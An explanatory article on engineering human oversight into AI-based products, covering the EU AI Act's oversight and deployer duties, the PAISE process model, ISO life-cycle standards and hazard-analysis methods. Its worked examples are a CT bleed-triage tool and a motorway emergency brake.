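# Human oversight requirements in engineering methods for AI-based systems

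## What is human oversight of an AI-based system, and who requires it?

Human oversight is the planned supervision of a running AI-based system by people who can detect problems and intervene to reduce harm. An AI-based system is any product or installation in which an AI component, usually a trained model, performs at least one function. Engineers who build such products must decide whether someone has to supervise the system while it runs, what that person must be able to do, and how to show that the oversight works. European Union law already requires human oversight for products it classes as high-risk.

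*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that reads head CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides on treatment. The tool can miss a bleed, a diagnosis can come late, or a healthy patient can undergo a needless procedure.

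In Gaube and colleagues' example, the tool is overseen by a senior radiologist who audits decisions and by clinical safety officers who watch for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. The radiologist who reads the scans has a different role. She uses the tool to do her own job, under time pressure, and may get to a scan with a low score only hours later. If the hospital lets the tool triage patients by itself, the overseers may be the only people who could notice a pattern of missed bleeds.

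### How systems engineering frames the question

Systems engineering is the discipline of developing a complex product as a whole, including the people who will work with it. Teams follow a process model, a prescribed sequence of development phases with the activities and results of each. The V-model is the best-known way to depict one. The team works down the left arm from what users need to what the system must do, then to an architecture, then to single components. Developers build the components at the bottom or, for an AI component, gather data and train a model. They then work up the right arm, testing the components, then the assembled parts, then the whole system, each time against the description at the same height on the left.

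Some of those tests are verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and others are validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in real use. The two can give very different results for oversight. A stop button that halts the tool when pressed passes verification, but it fails validation if nobody on the night shift ever notices that they should press it.

A requirement is a testable statement of what the system, or a person working with it, has to do. "The radiologist shall be able to move any scan to the top of the list, whatever score the tool gave it" is a requirement, but "The radiologist shall remain in control" is not, because no test could show that it had been violated. Artefacts are the documents, models and records that a method requires the team to produce and maintain, such as the list of hazards, the requirements specification and the test reports.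 Traceability means that the links between these artefacts are recorded, so an auditor can follow them from the hazard "missed bleed" to a requirement, a button on a screen and a test result.

In this scheme, human supervision is a protective measure like any other. When the team finds a danger it cannot eliminate by technical means, it assigns part of the job of controlling that danger to a person. The person's task then needs requirements and tests, just as a sensor or a piece of software does.

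### In the loop, on the loop, in command

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. "Human in command" usually means the broader authority to decide whether, when and for what purpose an organisation uses the system. For example, a hospital's medical director can be in command of the CT tool without reviewing any scans.

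People use phrases like "human in the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that this one covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose to classify roles by cause and effect instead of by where the person stands in the process. If the process cannot produce an effective output without the person's contribution, the person is a necessary link, and they compare the role to a gate. If the output would take effect without that contribution, but the person could prevent or change it, the role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

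Human-factors researchers have for decades sorted automation by degree, using a levels-of-automation scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. This is just one more step on the scale, but for Baum and Laux it is the step that matters, because if the human does not respond, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

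The test is easy to apply to a judge who consults a risk score before deciding on parole. The judge is a gate because the score alone does not release anyone. He would still be a gate if he followed the score every time, which suggests that we can learn little from the category about the quality of the supervision.

A self-driving car is a harder case because the driver's role depends on the decision. If the car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it reroutes around traffic by default and the driver may overrule it, the driver is a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either, but somebody may still adjust the braking thresholds beforehand, which Baum and Laux also count as corrective influence and call anticipatory. The CT tool also involves more than one decision. The radiologist is a gate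 for the diagnosis, because none exists until she makes one. If the tool reorders her worklist automatically, she is at best a switch for the order in which patients get attention. A team that labels the whole product "human in the loop" overlooks her different role in ordering the worklist.

Oversight also differs in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person can act before a particular output takes effect, even if they review outputs in batches hours after the system produces them. Asynchronous oversight, such as reading last week's logs, can only improve future outputs. The senior radiologist's audit is normally asynchronous, so it protects only future patients.

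Baum and Laux then define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They treat this role as always corrective. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case and does so without looking is in the loop but is not an overseer. The same person may hold both roles, as the radiologist does if the hospital also asks her to watch for tool failures, but Baum and Laux warn that running a process erodes the critical distance needed to supervise it. If nobody else is available, they suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or building in prompts that show the operator where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

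The definition by Gaube and colleagues is less strict about structure, since it leaves open whether the overseer may also be a necessary link. It requires deliberate activity by people assigned to monitor and intervene. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so occupying the right position is not enough.

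Causal power is the means to change what happens. The senior radiologist who discovers on Friday that the tool sent a bleeding patient to the bottom of Monday's list understands the error but can no longer change what happened to that patient. Lack of power also seems to affect how people see their own part. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The experiment did not measure how well people supervised, but its results bear on accountability because moral responsibility typically requires both a causal contribution and enough understanding of the situation. An employer who gives the overseer no real choice has someone to name in an incident report but little actual oversight. Gaube and colleagues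 describe the same failure as an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation and the system to recognise a risk and deal with it. A doctor who sees a score of 3% and has a working override has no reason to use it if nothing indicates that the tool does badly on scans blurred by movement. Baum and Laux describe a subtler case, in which an intensive care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her sense of what a dangerous patient looks like. She can override the system, but her judgement about when to do so is not fully independent of it.

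The third condition is self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an overseer who is fatigued or drunk. Sterz and colleagues mention a seizure, which may take away power and understanding at once, but they keep self-control as a separate condition because a sober, rested person can still lack both. For an engineering team, a realistic example is an overseer in the eleventh hour of a night shift.

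An overseer with fitting intentions is willing to do the work. Someone who sees that a scan looks wrong and could reopen the case, but does not bother to, fails only this requirement. Willingness is a concern for designers as well as personnel departments, because designers decide how the task is set up, and a badly designed task can wear down a person who started out willing. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, domain experts supervised an AI that graded student tests, with 82 answers to cover in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

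The "if and only if" makes the four conditions a demanding definition of effectiveness, because oversight that falls short on any one of them is not effective. The definition does not specify how much of each is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept that the same oversight may count as effective in one context and not in another, and Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

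### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, the central text on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems. The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A warning in the manual would be unlikely to satisfy this requirement by itself.

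Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Engineers call the risk that remains after all protective measures residual risk. A provider who ships a weak model and counts on a person to catch its errors is using oversight to replace measures it is meant to supplement.

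Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must identify measures to build into the product, where technically feasible, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the CT tool, a warning about poor image quality would belong in the product, and the hospital would be responsible for a weekly audit by a senior radiologist. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator (as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page).

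Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. For each ability, the table gives an example from the CT tool and the condition from Sterz and colleagues that the ability most closely supports. This matching is an interpretation and is not part of the law.

| Ability under paragraph 4 | With the CT tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits; monitor it for anomalies | The doctor knows which scans the tool handles badly | Epistemic access |
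| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | She knows that a low score tempts her to skim | Epistemic access |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a 30% score means | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves a low-scored scan up the list | Causal power |
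| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A safety officer switches the tool off and the list returns to order of arrival | Causal power |

Nothing in the right-hand column concerns tiredness or motivation. The provider must also only supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do these things, and need not guarantee that they will. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled when an overseer understands a system's limits sufficiently, or when oversight is "effective", and this makes the article hard to use in conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a product meets the law.

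Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

That paragraph fits poorly with the claim that oversight is always corrective. It requires the deployer to get confirmation from two people before acting, which is a gate by any reading, and the Act treats this as human oversight. Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. Their distinction is useful for analysing a design, but a provider should not expect a regulator to use it to interpret Article 14.

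### What the deployer owes, and from when

Article 26 covers some of what Article 14 leaves out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement concerns causal power, and the support requirement is the closest either article comes to addressing staffing levels and shift lengths. Deployers may organise their own resources as they choose when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated.

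Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. They must report a serious incident immediately, and to the provider first. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months in most cases, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace.

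As of October 2026, these requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but supporting standards and national authorities were late, and the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The CT tool, as a medical device, would normally fall under the later date.

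The rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

The amendment also changes who will write the oversight rules for some products. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other provisions, where a listed product law protects people at least equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A maker of medical AI may therefore have to wait until then to learn how much of the article applies to its device. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when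 it makes rules under the aviation regulation.

The same law softened the general duty of AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The law did not change Article 26, so people assigned to oversight still need the necessary competence.

### Where else the duty comes from

Oversight duties are older than the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux consider it weaker than Article 14 of the AI Act, because an employee who rubber-stamps each result can satisfy its wording, whereas Article 14 requires the overseer to be effective. Langer and colleagues report that four countries outside the EU (Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and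 Uganda) also have rules in force that call for human involvement, though these are less detailed than the AI Act's. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, traces the expectation to the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which presented oversight as a guard against misuse and use outside the intended purpose. National regulators have begun to add guidance. For example, AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has a guideline devoted to Article 14.

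## Where does human oversight enter a process model for AI products?

Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not specify when in development the team should start thinking about the overseer. A team that starts late has already settled the architecture, and the overseer has to use whatever screens and buttons exist. A process model could prevent this by having the team consider the overseer's needs in an early phase.

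PAISE, the Process Model for AI Systems Engineering, is an attempt to adapt systems engineering to products that contain trained models. It comes from CC-KING, a competence centre run by three research institutions in Karlsruhe. Fraunhofer IOSB, the applied-research institute that leads the centre, calls PAISE the world's first process model for AI systems engineering. This is partly a sales claim, since the institute also offers a software toolkit and consulting. The fullest account is CC-KING's *PAISE® Das Vorgehensmodell für KI-Engineering*, a German white paper from 2021.

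### Why its authors wanted a new model

Hasterok and Stompe (2022), in *PAISE®*, give two reasons why products with machine learning are hard to develop. The behaviour of a trained component depends on data from other components in operation, and nobody can predict how well the component will perform. They assess established process models against these two difficulties.

The waterfall model follows fixed phases in a fixed order, which leaves no room to experiment with a component whose performance is unknown. The V-model allows repetition, because a team can redo a design phase when the matching test fails. But Hasterok and Stompe criticize it for not explaining how to coordinate hardware and data-driven software that different groups develop in parallel. For instance, if the camera team picks a different lens, the detector's training images may no longer resemble the camera's output.

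Scrum, in which developers work through a list of tasks in short cycles, is flexible enough for experiments. But agile developers prefer working software to comprehensive documentation, which conflicts with engineers' practice of building complex technical products from specifications and keeping records. CRISP-DM, a 1996 process for data-mining projects, ignores the components that produce the data.

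Neither difficulty concerns the people who will supervise the finished product, and Hasterok and Stompe do not count missing oversight among the faults of the older process models. The second difficulty still matters for oversight, because a team that does not know how often its model will fail cannot know how often a person will have to step in, or whether one person could handle the work. Any early decision about supervision is therefore provisional, and the team needs a set time to revisit it.

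### Phases, checkpoints and artefacts

PAISE has seven phases, listed in the table below. In the third, the team splits the product into subsystems with defined interfaces. It treats datasets as components too, along with "enabling systems", such as a simulator, that engineers need for development but do not ship.

The fifth phase is a loop. The team refines the specification of each component, specialists develop the components in parallel, and everyone meets at a checkpoint to integrate what is ready and test it against the requirements for the whole product. They can schedule checkpoints by feature, by maturity or by the calendar. If a component is not ready, they use its previous version or a simulation instead. When the tests fail, the team repeats the loop, and it may change its approach or even replace machine learning with a conventional statistical method.

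The team maintains four artefacts throughout the project. The system model shows the components and how they depend on each other, and the role distribution records who is responsible for what in each phase. The data documentation covers the origin and quality of the data and what the team did to them. The documentation for external examinations lists the properties that the product must demonstrate to outsiders such as public authorities, with the evidence for each. CC-KING gives safety and IT security as typical contents of this documentation and adds that it can also cover explainability, controllability or whether the records would stand up in court. Controllability, which is optional, is the closest that any of the four artefacts comes to human oversight.

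| Phase | What bears on supervision | Part of the users |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and problem understanding | Nothing directly; the team describes the present state and the desired one | Informed |
| 2. Requirements and solution approach | Whether the AI may actively control processes; degree of autonomy; first risk assessment | Consulted |
| 3. Functional decomposition | Which subsystem performs which function | Consulted |
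| 4. Component specification and checkpoint strategy | How good the AI component must be, and how to prove it | Consulted |
| 5. Development cycle | Tests of the whole product at each checkpoint | Consulted |
| 6. Handover | Operating manual with escalation levels; plans for spotting faulty behaviour | Consulted |
| 7. Operation and maintenance | Monitoring and updating of the model | None |

### May the AI control anything?

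Most phases include guiding questions for the team. The most important one for supervision, in phase 2, is whether the AI should be able to actively control processes. For the CT tool, the team would have to decide whether it should show a probability of haemorrhage next to a scan or move the scan up or down the list. Another question in phase 2 concerns the risks of harm to people and their surroundings.

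The team must also classify the product by its degree of autonomy. For vehicles, CC-KING points to the levels of driving automation in the standard SAE J3016, and for factories, to a five-step scale from Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German industry network. Phase 2 also includes a first risk assessment. By the end of the phase, the team knows whether the machine acts, how independently it does so and who might get hurt, which is enough to notice that the product may need an overseer. But the guiding questions do not cover who this person would be, what they would see or how long they would have to react.

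CC-KING's white paper, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, advises teams that choose an AI solution to take the coming legal requirements into account in phase 2. It gives documentation duties and a risk management system as examples. It does not mention human oversight at this point, although the proposal already contained an article on it.

Users first give their views in this phase. CC-KING gives them an advisory role, judging whether the product is practical and pointing out defects, and says they have particular experience with the interface between person and application. Such conversations can bring up oversight even if the process model does not require it. In *Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*, van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues interviewed people about a tool that drafts reports for the Netherlands Police, and a wish to control the output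 came up in the first round. Whether a PAISE team hears a similar wish depends on whom it invites and what it asks.

### An emergency brake that cannot count on its driver

CC-KING's running example is an emergency braking system for cars on motorways. The system uses a single front camera to detect vehicles ahead and estimate their distance and relative speed, and it brakes if there is a risk of a rear-end collision. It does not steer or maintain the following distance in normal driving.

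In phase 2, the imaginary team sets two targets. The system must resolve 99% of critical situations without any action by the driver, and it may brake without cause at most once in 100 million (10⁸) operating hours. The team also establishes that the system cannot count on drivers to brake in time, because it is there to help those who are not paying attention, and that drivers usually cannot abort unwarranted braking in time.

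The second fact rules out relying on the driver to cancel, because in most cases the car would have braked before she could do so. The burden of safety therefore moves from the driver to the machine, which must make false activations so rare that nobody needs to cancel them, as the limit of one in 10⁸ hours ensures.

CC-KING does not explain how it arrived at the two figures. They are hard to compare, since one is a share of dangerous situations and the other a rate per hour of driving, but being so strict about false activations has a plausible reason. If the system misses an emergency, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it and may still brake herself, whereas braking when the road ahead is clear creates a new danger, mostly for the people behind.

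Under this limit, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year could together have only three false activations a year. To demonstrate this by test driving alone, with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300 million hours without a false activation, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night. The team would therefore have to rely largely on simulation, recorded data and reasoning about the design. A design that does not rely on the person's help thus needs much stronger evidence about the machine. CC-KING notes that approval of the brake will require detailed, traceable evidence of how good its results are.

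### How the burden travels through the design

The targets for the whole car then become targets for its parts. The detector, a neural network that finds vehicles in the camera images, must detect each vehicle at least twice during one second of visibility, at distances of up to 50 metres. It must do this for more than 99.8% of vehicles. The next component may discard anything detected less often as an error, which helps prevent the car from braking for things that are not there.

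Because the network processes single images, the team restates the target as two detections in 25 consecutive frames. Training requires another measure, and the team chooses how closely the network's outlines match the real ones. CC-KING calls this a break in the requirements, since the team trains the network to draw accurate outlines and hopes that it will then detect vehicles often. The white paper traces only the limit on missed vehicles down to this level. It does not specify how much each component may contribute to false activations, although the limit on false activations is the one that replaces the driver.

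At the second checkpoint in the example, the detector is less reliable than the component that decides when to brake was designed for. The team asks for a better detector and for a decision component that can work with weaker detections. At the next checkpoint, the decision component meets its targets, but the two components together still recognise fewer than 99% of the critical situations in the dataset. The team leaves the decision component as it is and goes back to improving the detector.

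Every remedy in this example is technical, which makes sense for a brake that acts faster than people can. For other products, a checkpoint would be a good time to reconsider function allocation, the decision about which tasks the machine performs and which a person does, because it is often the first time anyone sees how the model behaves inside the product. If the CT tool missed too many small bleeds, the team could let it move suspect scans up the list but not move low-scored ones down. PAISE allows such a change in the refinement step but does not prompt the team to consider it.

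The braking example does include one person who supervises the AI. When the hardware and software are final but the brake's performance is still unknown, the team tests it in real traffic with a safety driver, who can brake if the system fails to. CC-KING does not explain what she can do about false activations, which ordinary drivers usually cannot abort. A trained driver who expects trouble may react faster, but the test plan would still need some other protection for the cars behind.

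### The driver is missing from the system model

The system model for the brake contains a camera, a detector, a decision component and the brake control, plus the datasets and enabling systems that the developers need. It does not contain the driver, because PAISE defines a component as a subsystem, an enabling system or a dataset. Hasterok and Stompe allow several system models for one product, for electrical currents, mechanical forces or data exchange, but they do not describe one for the interaction between the product and its user.

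Leaving people out of the model does little harm for the emergency brake, because the driver has no part in its safety, but for the CT tool it would hide the people on whom safety partly depends. A doctor who has to notice a wrong score needs certain information at a certain time, and an engineer who leaves her out of the model has no interface to specify. The team could include her as a subsystem, but it would have to think of that itself.

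The checkpoint strategy has a related weakness. CC-KING's example maturity levels for scheduling checkpoints start with a proof of concept and basic functions, move on to performance, and end with user-friendliness. A team that works in this order will have tuned its model before it finds out whether anyone can understand the warnings. However, the levels are only examples, and a team can test the overseer's screen at the first checkpoint.

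PAISE also uses "risk" in two senses. The risks that justify the loop of refinement and checkpoints are, as CC-KING makes clear in a footnote, risks to the project, such as poor data or a model that never gets good enough. The risk assessment in phase 2 covers harm to people, as do the safety officers, who estimate risks and make sure the product stays within critical limits. A team can therefore reduce the project's risks at every checkpoint without anyone asking whether the overseer could prevent an injury.

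### Handover and operation

In phase 6 the developers hand the product to the people who will run and maintain it. They write an operating manual, documentation for the service department and a maintenance plan. The manual includes escalation levels for faults. For the CT tool, one level might be a warning to the doctor that a scan is blurred, and a higher one a call to the clinical safety officer, who can switch the tool off. Hasterok and Stompe say that each level should list the measures to take, and that the team should ideally have worked these out during development.

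That advice is important for supervision because an escalation level is useless if the product cannot detect the fault or the person it alerts cannot act. A team that first considers escalation while writing the manual can only describe the controls it has already built. The guiding questions for this phase also come too late. They cover how to monitor the model for faulty behaviour and who is responsible for such behaviour if the system keeps learning in operation, and both answers could change the design.

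In the braking example, the system and its manufacturer do most of the monitoring. The system checks itself to a limited extent by comparing its results with those of simple methods that do not use machine learning. At the yearly service, technicians check its parameters, and someone analyses whatever the self-monitoring has flagged. The manufacturer also collects new road data and tests whether the brake recognises new, unusually shaped vehicles that were not in the training data, such as shuttle minibuses. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is asynchronous oversight.

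CC-KING's role table gives neither users nor safety officers a part in the operation phase. The commissioning company is responsible for that phase, and the project manager is kept informed. The table assigns duties within a development project, so the omission does not mean that CC-KING expects products to run without operators. But a team that fills in the table as it stands will not have named the overseer or decided who trains and relieves them.

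### What a PAISE team has to add

PAISE has no separate step or artefact for human oversight. The relevant material is spread over several phases, and a team that already has oversight in mind will be able to fit each part of it into the process. But a team that hasn't considered oversight could complete all seven phases and not discover the gap until an examiner asks for evidence under Article 14.

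A team could add the missing parts without going against PAISE, which Hasterok and Stompe describe as a template that companies can and should adapt. For the CT tool, after asking about active control, the team could ask whether a person could catch the resulting errors in time, a question that needs its own techniques. It could include the doctor and the safety officer in the system model, write testable requirements for what each must be able to do, and test these with real doctors at the checkpoints. The team would then record the results under controllability in the documentation for external examinations.

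For a dangerous product, part of that file could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its setting. SACE, a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building such a case while they develop an autonomous system, one that can make decisions without direct human control. One of its stages covers operation outside the conditions the designers planned for, when many designs rely on a person to take over. A team with such a design would have to argue that the person can take over in the time available, while the makers of the emergency brake would have to argue that its safety does not depend on the driver.

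There is little evidence on how PAISE performs in practice, and none of it concerns oversight. Hasterok and Stompe report that an industrial partner, Hypercon Solutions, successfully used PAISE to structure a project on producing high-performance concrete, and that trials with other partners were under way. They list how to involve certification bodies in development as an open question.

### The human role in the ISO standards

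PAISE takes many of its activities from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard on system life cycles. For example, PAISE's first two phases cover the standard's processes for analysing the mission, defining stakeholder needs and setting system requirements, and its handover corresponds to the standard's transition process. The standard is broader and less specific than PAISE. According to a summary of the current edition by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2023), it prescribes no particular life-cycle model or development method, so a team could follow it with PAISE, a V-model or another approach.

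The standard includes people at a more basic level, as possible elements of a system. The edition that CC-KING cites (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2015) lists humans alongside hardware, software, data and procedures such as operator instructions. On that view, the radiologist and the instructions she follows can both be part of the system that the engineers are designing. PAISE uses a narrower list to define its components. A newer edition of the standard, which IEEE (2023) lists as current, came out in May 2023.

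ISO/IEC 5338 extends this framework to AI. ISO (2023) published the first edition in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards has since adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 5338 : 2023* (2024). The standard keeps the purpose of each process it takes from 15288 and adds notes on what is different about AI. It also introduces new processes, such as one for data engineering.

The standard covers the human role most directly in its process for defining system requirements (clause 6.4.3). Under this clause, the team should consider how much autonomy the system has and whether there is a human in the loop. If there is, the team should define which decisions that person can make about the system's behaviour. PAISE has no equivalent of this last point. The standard's example, however, is a person who sets or adjusts thresholds for the system's performance. Baum and Laux would call this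 anticipatory influence, which is very different from stopping a particular decision before it takes effect.

The same clause notes that AI adds no activities or tasks to this process. The standard recommends considering the human role ("should") but does not require it ("shall"). It does require an organisation with a safety-related AI system to have an audit trail covering matters such as the origin of the data, the risk analysis and the decisions. An assessor can ask to see the audit trail, but has less evidence for judging whether a team considered the overseer carefully.

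The risk management process (clause 6.3.4) covers the problem of the emergency brake, where a system keeps making potentially harmful decisions too quickly for a person to verify. It gives some decisions of self-driving vehicles as an example. The suggested remedies are mostly technical. Engineers can limit what the system may do, such as never letting a climate control heat beyond a safe temperature, or add fixed rules, such as never opening the boot at high speed even if the driver seems to have asked for it. They can also include dangerous situations in the training data and the tests. People then analyse how well the automated risk management worked.

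When negotiating the supply of a system (clause 6.1.2), the supplier and customer should discuss monitoring or intervention during operation, because performance may change with the data the system receives in use. A hospital buying the CT tool could use this negotiation to settle who watches for drift, who may intervene and how quickly the supplier must respond.

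## How do engineers decide whether a person must supervise, and whether a person can?

A process model can specify when a team should think about supervision, but the team still has to decide whether the product is too dangerous to run without a person watching it, and whether that person could prevent the harm.

Whether a product needs human supervision and whether a person can provide it are questions with potentially different answers, but people tend to treat them as one. A team that does so puts someone in charge of a product because it is dangerous, which leaves it just as dangerous. The motorway emergency brake, for example, acts too fast for the driver to help. If a product needs supervision that nobody can provide, the team has to change the product, limit where it runs, or not ship it.

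### Safer design comes first

Safety engineers deal with a hazard in a fixed order. They first try to remove it through design. If they cannot, they add protective devices, such as a guard or an automatic cut-off. They rely on information and training only for the risk that remains. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, sets out this order, and Article 9(5) of the AI Act contains a similar one. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and then inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

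Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the Act's high-risk requirements into 87 obligations and count each of these three steps as a separate obligation. They found that only a minority of the 87 directly address risks specific to AI, while most concern processes and documents. A team therefore cannot rely on the Act to identify its system's hazards and has to find them itself.

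The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. A design change works no matter who is on duty. A protective device works as long as someone maintains it and nobody turns it off. A warning works only if a person reads it, remembers it and acts on it. Supervision comes near the end because it also depends on human performance, even when the team builds alarms and stop buttons to support it.

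Suppose the hazard with the CT tool is that a patient with a bleed waits too long because the tool gave her scan a low score. Forbidding the tool to move scans down the list would not fully prevent this, because every scan it moves up pushes others down. The team could let the tool show scores without reordering the list. That would remove the hazard, but patients whose bleeds the tool finds would no longer be treated sooner. If the hospital wants to keep that benefit, a protective device can limit the harm, such as a timer that moves any scan to the top after 45 minutes. The team then only has to decide whether a person should watch the list to protect patients who cannot wait 45 minutes.

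Drawing on interviews with managers who run AI applications, Salgado-Criado (2025) argues in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that every application needs oversight, whatever its level of risk, because any of them can degrade. He uses "oversight" more broadly than safety engineers do, since it serves technical and business goals as well as safety, and a machine may carry it out. A shop needs some way to notice that its pricing model has gone wrong, for example, but this does not require a person at a screen all day. For products that can injure people, the order of risk controls is the better guide to whether a person must supervise, because it makes the team try more dependable measures first.

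### Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation started with lists of what people and machines each do better. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published one in a report on air traffic control. The group judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at reacting quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once.

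Such lists go out of date, since trained models can now recognise patterns. They also compare people and machines one task at a time. An engineer who automates whatever the machine does better leaves the rest to a person, without asking whether the remaining tasks make a job that anyone can do well. Those tasks typically include watching a reliable machine for rare faults.

The levels-of-automation scale, which Baum and Laux use to separate approval from veto, replaced the choice between person and machine with degrees of automation. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by setting separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On their scale, the CT tool is highly automated in analysis but not automated at all in choosing treatment. These levels are useful for describing a design, but the team still needs another way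 to decide which level is right and what the person needs from the machine at that level.

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, examines the second problem in more depth. Its main tool is an interdependence table. The rows list tasks and the capacities each requires, and the columns show who could perform them and who could support the performer. Designers mark whether each performer can do the job alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help or cannot do it, and whether the supporter could help. Wherever support would help, the supporter must be able to see what the performer is doing, predict what it will do next, and influence it.

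One row for the CT tool might be "spot a small bleed on a blurred scan". The tool does this unreliably. The radiologist could do it better, but only once she opens the scan, and a low score gives her no reason to open it soon. The table therefore shows that she needs to learn the scan is blurred while it is still in the queue.

Salgado-Criado applies a similar comparison to the overseer's job. He would give it to people or machines, whichever are better on speed, reliability, cost and precision. If neither is better on all four, a hybrid may be best. Most real cases probably fall into this group, where the rule gives little guidance. He is more specific about urgent responses, and reports that regulation, industry standards and research all point to the benefits of automating them. Software can also reduce an overseer's workload, for example by handling the low-priority alerts that swamp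 anti-money-laundering teams.

*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) cites the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted the allocation of functions between people and AI systems to "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice". Engineers cannot tell whether a design does this by comparing speed and cost.

### Treating the overseer as a controller

An interdependence table shows where people and machines rely on each other, but it is not a systematic search for ways this reliance could cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for doing such a search that covers people as well as machines.

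STPA describes both people and software as controllers, which give commands to a process, receive feedback from it, and act on a model of its state. This is called the process model in software and the mental model in a person. If the model is wrong, an accident can happen even though every component works as designed. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a computer disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its process model wrongly represents the craft as being on the ground.

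The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient's death from a bleed that doctors treated too late. It also identifies the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. For example, "a patient with a bleed waits longer than her condition allows" is a hazard, and "the radiologist is distracted" is one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with causes, because naming some causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

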